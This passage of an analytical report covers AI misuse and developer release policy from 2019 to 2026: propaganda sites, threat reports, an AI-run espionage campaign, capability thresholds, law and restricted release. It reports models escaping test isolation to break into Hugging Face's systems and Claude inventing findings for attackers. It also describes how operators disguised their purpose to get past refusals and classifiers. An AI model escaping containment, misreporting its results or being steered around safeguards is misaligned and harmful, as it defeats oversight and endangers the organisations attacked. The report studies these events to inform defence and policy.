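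News reports are a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is. Faked recordings of politicians are made to be heard, but people who use a model to write malware try to hide it, so the low figure for cyberattacks may reflect what journalists could find. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses covert operations and harms that attract little attention.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

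Researchers can rarely observe an operation both before and after it adopts a language model. *Generative propaganda*, by Morgan Wack and colleagues, examined one such case. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University revealed that DC Weekly, which looked like an American news site, belonged to a Russian influence operation. Wack's team had already downloaded the site's articles, and it analyzed 22,889 of them from April to November of that year.

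Until September 20, 2023, the site copied articles from other outlets almost word for word, often just replacing the outlet's name with its own. The operators then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite the articles, so the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere. Some articles still contained notes from the model, including a statement that it had favored Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively. Evidently nobody was reading every article before publication, so the operators had avoided much of the checking that Brown and colleagues expected to limit such campaigns.

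Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had published unusually little in the two months before the change, so the researchers compared the new output with the busier period before those months to avoid exaggerating the effect.

Wack and colleagues also measured how many topics the articles covered. If pᵢ is the share of an article that concerns topic i, its entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

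The average entropy of an article rose from 0.29 to 0.45, where 0 means the article covers a single topic and higher values mean it covers several topics more evenly. This measures the mix of topics within an article, which is not quite the same as the range of subjects on the site. A separate analysis found more coverage of guns, crime and international news. The war between Israel and Hamas began less than three weeks after the site adopted AI, but the increases in coverage of guns and crime remained after the researchers accounted for articles about Israel and Ukraine.

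To test persuasiveness, the researchers surveyed 880 American adults using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Articles from both periods made readers much more likely to agree with their main claims. The earlier articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers' ratings of the site's credibility differed between the periods by only about a hundredth of the scale (p = 0.513).

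The main weakness of this before-and-after design is that something else may have changed in September 2023, such as the site's staff or budget. Wack and colleagues acknowledge this, and the site did change its sources at the same time. The site had stolen its earlier articles from professional outlets, so the study does not compare the model with propagandists who write their own material.

Most of the rewritten news probably served to make the site look genuine, so that readers would believe a small number of invented stories. One of these falsely claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. A study of how persuasive individual articles are would miss most of the credibility that the ordinary news gave the site.

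### OpenAI's threat reports

OpenAI's reports cover operations that its investigators found and stopped. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes an apparent Chinese surveillance operation and a campaign that produced anti-American content. Four of the ten cases in OpenAI's June report probably originated in China, according to the summary Schneier quotes in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025). The cases included espionage, fraud, covert influence and deceptive employment schemes.

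OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found that malicious users mostly added AI to methods they already used. For instance, a criminal network apparently based in Cambodia used AI to try to make its scams more efficient and reduce errors. Some groups also used several companies' models. One operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video generator.

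OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains eight case studies, four of them about covert influence operations. In the accompanying summary, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI again stressed that the groups in these cases combined models with ordinary websites and social media accounts. This supports the 2019 prediction that information about accounts would remain important.

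### A largely automated espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign that used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

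People chose the targets and approved important steps. Between those decisions, several copies of Claude, coordinated by the group's own software, did work such as looking for weaknesses and sorting stolen data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on a stage that a person then reviewed and approved in two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated from the timing and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

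That percentage measures how much of the work the group delegated to Claude, not how much more damage the group did than it could have done without Claude. The group relied mainly on existing open-source security tools. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so someone had to check its results, which reduced the time saved.

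The group disguised its purpose from Claude, and Anthropic noticed the campaign only after sustained activity. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the operation and closing accounts. Monitoring stopped a campaign that refusal training had not prevented, but only after some organizations had lost data.

A later Anthropic study covered 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (about 67 percent) had used AI to build attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

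### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones. All of them involved models less capable than Claude Fable and Mythos, except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities.

| Who used Claude | For what | What happened |
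|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking group linked to state espionage | Phishing, intrusions and theft of email | It targeted more than 20 organizations and stole over 300,000 identity records from one of them |
| One French-speaking activist | Attacks on European parties, media and think tanks | The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets |
| A French advertising agency | Political articles for about 70 fake news sites | It published at least 8,913 articles, most with little sign of an audience |
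| A consultant to Mali's intelligence service | Software to monitor the country's mobile networks | The system covers about 25 million SIM cards |
| A Chinese app company | Fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps | More than 4,700 personas talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| A weapons group in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | A test launch apparently failed |

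Anthropic found that AI mainly changed the cost and speed of the cyberattacks. One intrusion went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic says none of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of technique. However, the French-speaking activist exploited a previously undocumented software flaw, and a Chinese-speaking group found several unknown flaws in a security product. Defenders have no fix ready for a flaw that nobody has reported, even if the type of attack is familiar.

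The influence operations were less successful. AI-generated text did not bring the operators an audience unless they already had a way to reach one. Anthropic rated the operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to 6, for the widest impact. It gave the Kenyan posts a 1 and the French agency's sites a 2. The Central African operation reached a 4 because a local radio station broadcast its material daily.

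By 2026 people working for governments were using models both to write surveillance software and to analyze the data it collected. OpenAI had not included surveillance in the misuses it listed when it announced GPT-2, but Weidinger and colleagues anticipated it in 2021. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), a Chinese office that monitors religious groups had once needed many teams of analysts, but with an AI assistant it produced thousands of investigations a month. An Iranian unit used Claude to help analyze 155,216 tweets and identified 39 opposition accounts. Unlike propaganda, this work doesn't need an audience, so the user benefits directly from the labor saved.

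The dating company used both Claude and real people in its fraud. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or as many as 94 for each person it talked with. The company hired people for video calls, which Claude could not make, and mixed in about one of them for every three artificial profiles. Its instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, so a classifier that saw a single conversation had little evidence of fraud.

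### Research that could have aided biological weapons

Anthropic's five biology cases are the hardest to interpret. All five involved working scientists doing dual-use research, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked requests for help with a funding application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Investigators found that the requests came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

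Another researcher used Claude for several weeks to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers limited the researcher to older, weaker models, which the company judged had given mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 wrote an entire grant application in about an hour for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block this work, which aimed to weaken a virus. They also allowed most of the work in the last two cases, on venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons.

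Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. His description goes further than the published evidence, which shows secretive and potentially dangerous research but no weapons program. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

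The cases show that trained scientists at established institutions want to use these models, even if they have to hide their location. The uplift studies did not measure how much a model helps a laboratory that already has the staff and materials.

### The three tiers of 2019

Solaiman and colleagues expected government-backed groups to have the strongest means and motive to misuse GPT-2. The later cases fit that expectation. People whom OpenAI or Anthropic linked, with varying confidence, to Russia, China, Iran and the United Arab Emirates used models for espionage, propaganda and surveillance.

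But the 2019 report also assumed that limiting access would hardly affect state-backed groups, because they could train their own models. Instead, many of them used an American company's hosted model, and some went to considerable trouble to reach it, presumably because they found it better or more convenient than anything they could build or download. Hosting therefore gives developers more influence over these groups than the 2019 analysis suggested.

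That influence has limits. After Anthropic banned the Malian consultant, the surveillance system kept running with models on local computers. The platform for life scientists regained access to Claude within days of a ban, and it used another company's model for questions that Claude would refuse.

Solaiman and colleagues expected a delay before anyone in the middle tier built a working malicious product, and that delay has ended. By 2026 a small advertising agency was running dozens of fake news sites, and criminals were using AI agents to steal data from many companies at once.

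People with few skills appear most often in Google's study, where they used simple tools to make fake images, junk books and sexual pictures of classmates. Anthropic argues that in cybersecurity, the differences between skilled and unskilled attackers have begun to shrink. In August 2025 it reported that AI was making sophisticated cybercrime easier, and a year later it no longer considered skill a reliable sign of whether a state was behind an attack.

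The evidence that one person can now do the work of a team is stronger than the evidence that a novice can do the work of an expert. The French-speaking activist worked alone, but also built specialized tools and directed several AI agents, which suggests some technical ability. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group studied computing, and one had been an intern at a security company. Anthropic inferred how much Claude helped from what these people did with it. It could not observe what they would have achieved without Claude, which a controlled experiment tries to estimate.

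Outside computing, skill and resources still matter a great deal. The Yemeni group already had expertise and equipment, yet its rocket test seems to have failed. The biology cases involved professional scientists, several with access to laboratories.

### What the reports leave out

A company sees only the use of models it hosts, so its reports leave out anyone who runs an open-weight model privately. Stolen accounts also hide misuse, though to a lesser extent, by making it appear to come from an honest customer. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign using only other people's credentials.

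The published cases are also a doubly selected sample, since investigators must first notice the misuse and the company must then decide to publish it. Suppose that n₁ amateurs and n₂ state-backed groups misuse a model, and that investigators catch shares d₁ and d₂ of them. State-backed groups then make up this share of the detected cases:

n₂d₂ / (n₁d₁ + n₂d₂)

A large number of state-backed groups in a company's threat report is weak evidence of how often such groups misuse models, because the count depends on which cases investigators catch and which the company publishes. For example, if 900 amateurs and 100 state-backed groups misuse a model, and investigators catch half of the amateurs but only a tenth of the state-backed groups, they find 450 amateurs and 10 state-backed groups. The groups make up about 2 percent of detected cases, though they were 10 percent of all misusers. If the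 company publishes the ten most striking cases, state-backed groups might make up most of its report.

Companies also have an interest in what they publish, because a report can show that they are vigilant, support their case for regulation, or damage a competitor. In its September report, Anthropic accuses several Chinese rivals of copying Claude and emphasizes that its newest models' safeguards worked. It also admits failures, including a case in which Claude helped Chinese security officials over many sessions without any intervention. Outside confirmation makes some cases more convincing. Microsoft, for example, had independently described part of the Russian espionage campaign in July.

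### What monitoring costs users

Companies that monitor misuse more closely also learn more about honest users. When Anthropic uses Clio for general research, it discards clusters that come from too few accounts and uses a model to remove any whose descriptions contain private information. It skips both steps in safety investigations, because investigators need to find individual offenders, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results to accounts. Even the research summaries carry some risk, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from them.

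Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic does not keep their conversations, and Clio excludes those conversations. A hospital or law firm has good reason to want this, but the platform for life scientists also used a service with this protection, which hid the content of its requests. Ending these agreements could help Anthropic find more misuse, but honest customers would lose their confidentiality.

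Monitoring can even expose people who never chose to use the monitored model. Anthropic found that the Chinese company Moonshot had secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude while telling the customers they were using its own model, Kimi. The requests included an engineer's internal company code and working passwords, and surveillance footage of a person being tracked through hundreds of cameras in Chengdu.

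## Company thresholds, law and restricted release, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI never stated what finding would have stopped it from releasing the full GPT-2 in 2019. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy meant to settle such questions before a dangerous model existed. It described abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards each would require. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

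### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold describes a model ability that would greatly increase the risk of a disaster. The developer tests its models for that ability. If a model has it, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before releasing the model or, in the most serious cases, before developing it further.

Anthropic at first grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). At ASL-2, it trained models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protected their weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 added classifiers and stronger security. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead sets two thresholds for each type of risk, High and Critical. The table compares its thresholds for biology and cybersecurity with the weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

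| Threshold | What the model could do | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Replace rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection |
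| OpenAI, biology, High | Give novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats | Have strong safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the work without people | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or find and exploit useful flaws automatically | Have strong safeguards before release |
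| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

The frameworks cover only extreme harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It also requires a plausible path to the harm, a way to measure the relevant ability, and harm that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021. This fixed baseline, like the 2023 one in Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed. Most of the fraud and spam that developers find in their records would not meet these conditions, so they have to handle it through ordinary usage rules.

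The thresholds still leave much to judgment, because the company must decide whether a test score amounts to "significant" or "meaningful" help. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

### Applying safeguards before the risk was proved

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required stricter safeguards unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. The large improvement in Anthropic's small trial of bioweapons planning made that hard to show. The company had started preparing the protections when its best model did not yet need them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

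OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company treated the system as having reached the High threshold for biology, but acknowledged having no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

Acting without proof can be reasonable if a mistake in the other direction would cost much more. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, H the harm the safeguards would prevent if it has, and C their cost to honest users and the company. The safeguards are worthwhile when

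p × H > C

If the harm H is 50 times the burden C that the safeguards place on users, the safeguards are worthwhile whenever the probability p exceeds 2 percent. The argument depends on keeping C small. In 2025 Anthropic's classifiers blocked a narrow range of weapons questions, so the burden on most people was low. The much wider biology filter on Claude Fable 5 in 2026 burdened biologists far more, and would need a higher probability or a greater harm to justify it.

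Anthropic designed the ASL-3 safeguards to prevent extended help with a weapons project. It did not try to block every commonly available fact or every jailbreak. The company also introduced more than 100 security controls to stop people from stealing the weights, since a thief could run the model without any classifiers. One control requires two people to authorize access. Another limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights take up S gigabytes and at most r gigabytes can leave each hour, copying them takes at least

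S / r

hours. With invented figures of 1,000 gigabytes and 10 gigabytes an hour, a thief would need more than four days, which would give security staff time to notice.

These controls mainly target skilled criminals outside government. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of people bypassing a hosted model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little. That may be correct, but the company changed the standard in the same month it first claimed to meet it.

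### How the companies changed their commitments

Voluntary policies are weak because a company can revise its promises whenever it likes, including before they apply, and can leave open whether a model has triggered them. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before it developed models at the current one, explaining that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticized the company for the change. One reader accepted that Anthropic had changed its commitment, but asked whether releasing Opus 4 had technically broken it, since the company had not determined that the model had passed the ASL-3 threshold.

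Mass manipulation and disinformation had been a central concern in 2019, but OpenAI no longer treated them as a critical risk after revising its safety framework in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Later experiments and threat reports give this change some support, because language models saved propagandists labor without making them much more persuasive or giving them an audience. According to AINews, the revision also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

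Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies do not.

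Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that its tests had proved ambiguous, above all in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they were safe, but passing did not show that they were dangerous. Longer studies had not settled the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time researchers finished them. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but its own uncertainty about the danger made them hard to persuade. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation, and the third was the difficulty of protecting its most capable future models against the best-equipped states without government help.

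Behind the rewrite is an argument about competition. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Lipton had objected to withholding GPT-2 on similar grounds, and Shevlane and Dafoe had answered by asking what would be best if the whole field made the same decision. Anthropic's answer is a set of conditional promises:

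- If it is clearly ahead in building a very capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.
- If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their safeguards.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay.

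The promises don't cover the situation Anthropic considers likely, in which several companies are close together and some are careless. In April it added that it might also pause in other circumstances, but did not commit to doing so.

Anthropic offered more disclosure to make up for weaker promises. Every three to six months, it publishes risk reports that explain how a model's abilities, the likely threats and the safeguards relate to each other. In certain circumstances, outside experts must review a version with few or no redactions. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July and was still current on December 2, according to Anthropic (2026).

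On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, which it had not yet done. The company was also dealing with an incident in which its models had escaped their isolation during internal hacking tests and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

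*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began to rewrite the framework and strengthened its monitoring, which added about 20 percent to its computing costs. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so, and described stronger safeguards for its release. The threshold led OpenAI to spend more on safety, but the company decided which safeguards were adequate only when it had a valuable product waiting. Advance commitments are supposed to prevent that situation.

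### NIST's draft guidance, objective by objective

The US government also tried to describe good practice. In January 2025 the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a second draft of voluntary guidelines, known as AI 800-1. It wrote them partly to carry out Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked the same month. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) sets seven objectives, mainly for the companies that first develop a model:

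1. Identify potential misuse risk. Before training, the developer predicts a model's abilities from similar models already in use. For each threat, it describes who might misuse the model, what steps they would have to complete, where the model could help and what harm would follow. It then estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm, counting only the risk that the model adds to existing tools.
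2. Plan to manage the risk. The developer matches each dangerous ability with safeguards, considers their costs and benefits, and sets aside the time and money to build them. It also decides in advance what to do if they prove inadequate.
3. Protect the model from unauthorized access. If a model is safe only while its weights remain secret, the developer should not build it until it can protect them well enough, including from its own staff.
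4. Measure the risk. Cheap automated tests come first, followed by more expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. Testers should get the best performance they can from the model. Red teams should have resources comparable to a real attacker's, and no reason to want the model to pass.
5. Reduce the risk before release. The developer needs evidence that its safeguards work, and should leave a margin for error because attackers will keep learning after release. If too much risk remains, it should consider a delay or a more limited release.
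6. Monitor and respond to misuse. Automated systems look for abuse and people check what they find. The developer should also reward outsiders who report weaknesses, and promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith.
7. Disclose what it does. The developer publishes regular reports on its tests and safeguards, and shares confirmed cases of misuse with other companies and incident databases.

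NIST's draft brings together much of what researchers had learned since 2019. It starts by working out which steps of an attack a model would make easier. OpenAI had described likely abusers of GPT-2 but had not done this analysis. NIST also admits that testers can seldom imitate a real attacker accurately, and that a good score on one task may not predict performance on another.

CDT, a civil liberties group, and the research institute Data & Society had objected to the first draft, mainly because it excluded bias, discrimination and false statements by models, although people can deliberately use a model to spread prejudice. They also argued that the harms NIST did cover could not be understood separately from the ones it left out. For example, sexual images made without consent mostly target women and LGBTQ+ people, while automated filters often remove a disproportionate number of harmless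 images of LGBTQ+ people. A developer that ignored this might build a safeguard that harmed the group it was meant to protect.

The two groups also wanted developers to consult social scientists, public health experts and likely victims, as well as technical specialists. They asked for clearer guidance on how much risk a company may accept, and they wanted companies to disclose how they decide. Solaiman and colleagues had earlier asked developers to involve other disciplines and the wider public.

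The second draft meets some of these requests. It recommends red teams with relevant expertise and varied perspectives, and advises developers to tell the companies that build on a model how to manage its risks. But it still covers only deliberate harm to public safety or national security. It also lets each organization choose how much risk to tolerate, so two developers could follow all seven objectives and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

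### What the law requires

Several governments now require the largest developers to write and publish risk frameworks. This table shows the position on December 5, 2026.

| Rule | Main duties concerning misuse | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Test the model, including against deliberate attacks; assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents; protect the weights | Duties apply since August 2025; the European Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
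| EU code of practice for these models | Write a framework with risk levels, and decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Voluntary way to comply with the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, report on new models, notify the state of critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a similar framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
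| NIST's draft AI 800-1 | The seven objectives above | Voluntary |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. A company that follows the code therefore has to assess manipulation even if its own framework no longer treats it as a critical risk.

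California's law applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction. A company that substantially changes its framework must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

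SB 53 requires a company to disclose its own rules and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. This makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore its policy. The law does not set a capability threshold or list the safeguards a model needs, so a company can still adopt a weak policy. Anthropic keeps a separate framework to comply with such laws, so a change to its better-known policy does not necessarily change its legal duties.

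At the federal level, most action in 2026 took the form of agreements, advice and warnings. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated placing independent evaluators inside AI companies (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that Congress go further and require government agencies, or organizations they license, to test commercial models. Under his proposal, the government could also block a company from training or releasing a model that had reached a threshold without matching improvements in safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Such a law would make the voluntary thresholds of 2023 binding and take the final decision away from the company.

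### Restricted release returns

NIST's draft suggests staged release as one safeguard. A developer might offer a hosted service before publishing any weights, or start with a small audience, such as security professionals who can fix flaws before the model is widely available. Anthropic did much the same in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders.

Anthropic chose the participants itself. They included the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software, and large technology and security companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. About 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic favored organizations whose repairs would protect many other people. If Microsoft uses the model to find a flaw in Windows, a small clinic without access still benefits when it installs the update that fixes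 the flaw.

OpenAI relied more on having users apply for access. In February 2026 it started Trusted Access for Cyber, a program in which individuals could verify their identity and companies could request access for a whole team. Researchers who needed a less restricted model could apply to join a smaller, invitation-only group. Approved users still had to follow rules against stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission.

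Vetting users gives a company information that their requests don't contain. A classifier may be unable to distinguish a hospital administrator from a criminal who submits the same code, but the administrator can show that she works for the hospital. Since 2024, Anthropic's policy has allowed access controls and monitoring to replace some of the protections required for the public when users are sufficiently trusted. Its current policy also lets some of these users bypass its classifiers.

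However, a developer cannot tell from an identity check what someone will do later, and attackers can steal an approved account, much as the French-speaking activist used other people's credentials. The developer therefore still has to monitor vetted users, which may be difficult if those users work on confidential systems.

The most obvious objection to restricted release is that it is unfair. Large companies with security departments are the easiest to vet and the most useful partners, so they get the best tools first. A freelance researcher, a volunteer who maintains a small program, or a hospital in a country the developer does not serve may have a good reason for access but little chance of getting it. Solaiman and colleagues raised the same concern in 2019.

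Anderljung and Hazell's misuse-use trade-off shows why admission rules matter. Suppose that restricting a model prevents 95 percent of its misuse but also 60 percent of its legitimate security work. If the restriction affects individual uses equally in both groups, its targetedness ratio is about 1.6. If the developer instead admits many more applicants, and so prevents 80 percent of misuse but only 10 percent of legitimate work, the ratio rises to 8. Wider access could be the better policy even though it lets in more attackers, unless the additional misuse would be catastrophic.

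Restricted release also gives power to the company that decides who gets access. A security firm with early access may gain an advantage over its competitors, and the developer may also sell security products. Howard had made a similar objection to Fable 5's limits on AI research. Access rules set outside the company, which Shevlane proposed in 2022, would reduce this problem, but a government that wrote them might favor its own agencies and allies.

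The advantage that restricted release gives defenders is temporary. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the current period a "defender's window", in which defenders can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. Only five months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic was warning about the open-weight GLM-5.3. Restricting Mythos Preview was useful only to the extent that defenders repaired their software in those months. An organization that had no access and could not install updates quickly gained little.

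### The pause on general release

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had already delayed some launches. The pause has no fixed end date and will last until the classifiers improve.

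Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Amodei said no particular incident led to the delay. Such a delay slows the arrival of new abilities and does not depend on the misuse filters, unlike the release pause, which affects who can use abilities a model already has.

The pause reverses the approach Anthropic took with Fable 5 in June, when it released the model with a wide biology filter instead of delaying it. A pause affects all users, including programmers and historians whose requests carry little risk, whereas a wide filter mainly affects people who work on the blocked subjects. But a wide filter depends on effective classifiers, and Anthropic judged that its classifiers did not yet work well enough for the new models.

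Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the decision was right without knowing how often the classifiers failed and what the withheld models could do. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", which should eventually allow some independent checks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the announcement came as Anthropic faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, and that its shares rose on the news. Critics suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity when it withheld GPT-2, and the rise in Anthropic's shares invites the same suspicion. However, Anthropic also loses revenue by delaying a commercial product, whereas OpenAI was not selling GPT-2.

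### Withholding the cryptography findings

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography uses mathematics to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. The companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, reported them to the US government, and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected methods and are withholding how and exactly when they found the weaknesses.

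Government agencies had already issued warnings on December 2. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies jointly reported no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a separate notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both assessments can be true if attackers cannot yet use the weaknesses but might learn to, though the public had no way to check.

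This case resembles coordinated disclosure more closely than the GPT-2 case did, because a remedy exists. Newer NIST standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Organizations can switch without knowing how an attack would work, so withholding the method does little harm to most defenders.

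A bank with thousands of systems cannot tell from the announcement which to replace first, and bitcoin owners cannot tell whether it concerns the mathematics behind their digital signatures. Switching to new systems takes much longer than a software update. If the weaknesses affect encryption, switching will not protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

Announcing that a weakness exists also encourages others to look for it. Shevlane and Dafoe would ask how many attackers could then find it themselves. Two companies found it independently within months, which suggests that other well-equipped laboratories could too. This strengthens the case for a prompt warning, and it means the method may not stay secret for long. The companies noted that laboratories outside the United States also do such research.

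The Rupture Brief warns that two companies and the officials they consult are becoming the only ones who know where the internet's cryptography fails. Anthropic and OpenAI defend their research by pointing out that people come to trust cryptographic systems when repeated attempts to break them fail. But the companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The models may therefore refuse to give a university cryptographer who wants to test a system the kind of help that the companies' own researchers used. The companies could solve this by extending vetted access to academics.

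### The recommendations of 2019

In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues asked developers to build frameworks for weighing benefits and risks, share the work of analyzing risks, and talk to one another before publishing. Developers have made some progress on all three, though less on benefits than on risks.

Companies now have risk frameworks, and governments require some companies to have them. But the thresholds in these frameworks mainly determine when a risk needs safeguards. OpenAI's framework specifies how much death or damage counts as severe but has no comparable measure of a model's benefits. Anthropic's risk reports are supposed to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, which comes closer to the original request. Criticism from CDT and Data & Society shows that wider participation, which Solaiman and colleagues also wanted, remained a problem.

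Outside evaluators have much better access than OpenAI's four partners had in 2019, when each partner needed its own contract and OpenAI could block a paper on safety grounds. Under Anthropic's current policy, reviewers may publish their disagreements as long as they protect confidential information. Solaiman and colleagues had imagined that an institution might pass one check and gain access to several developers' models, but Anthropic and OpenAI vet users separately, so a researcher approved by one still has to apply to the other.

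The cryptography statement is the clearest example of developers coordinating before publishing. In 2019, OpenAI's staff often did not know whom to contact at other laboratories. In 2026, two direct competitors agreed on what to reveal and what to withhold, with the government involved early on.

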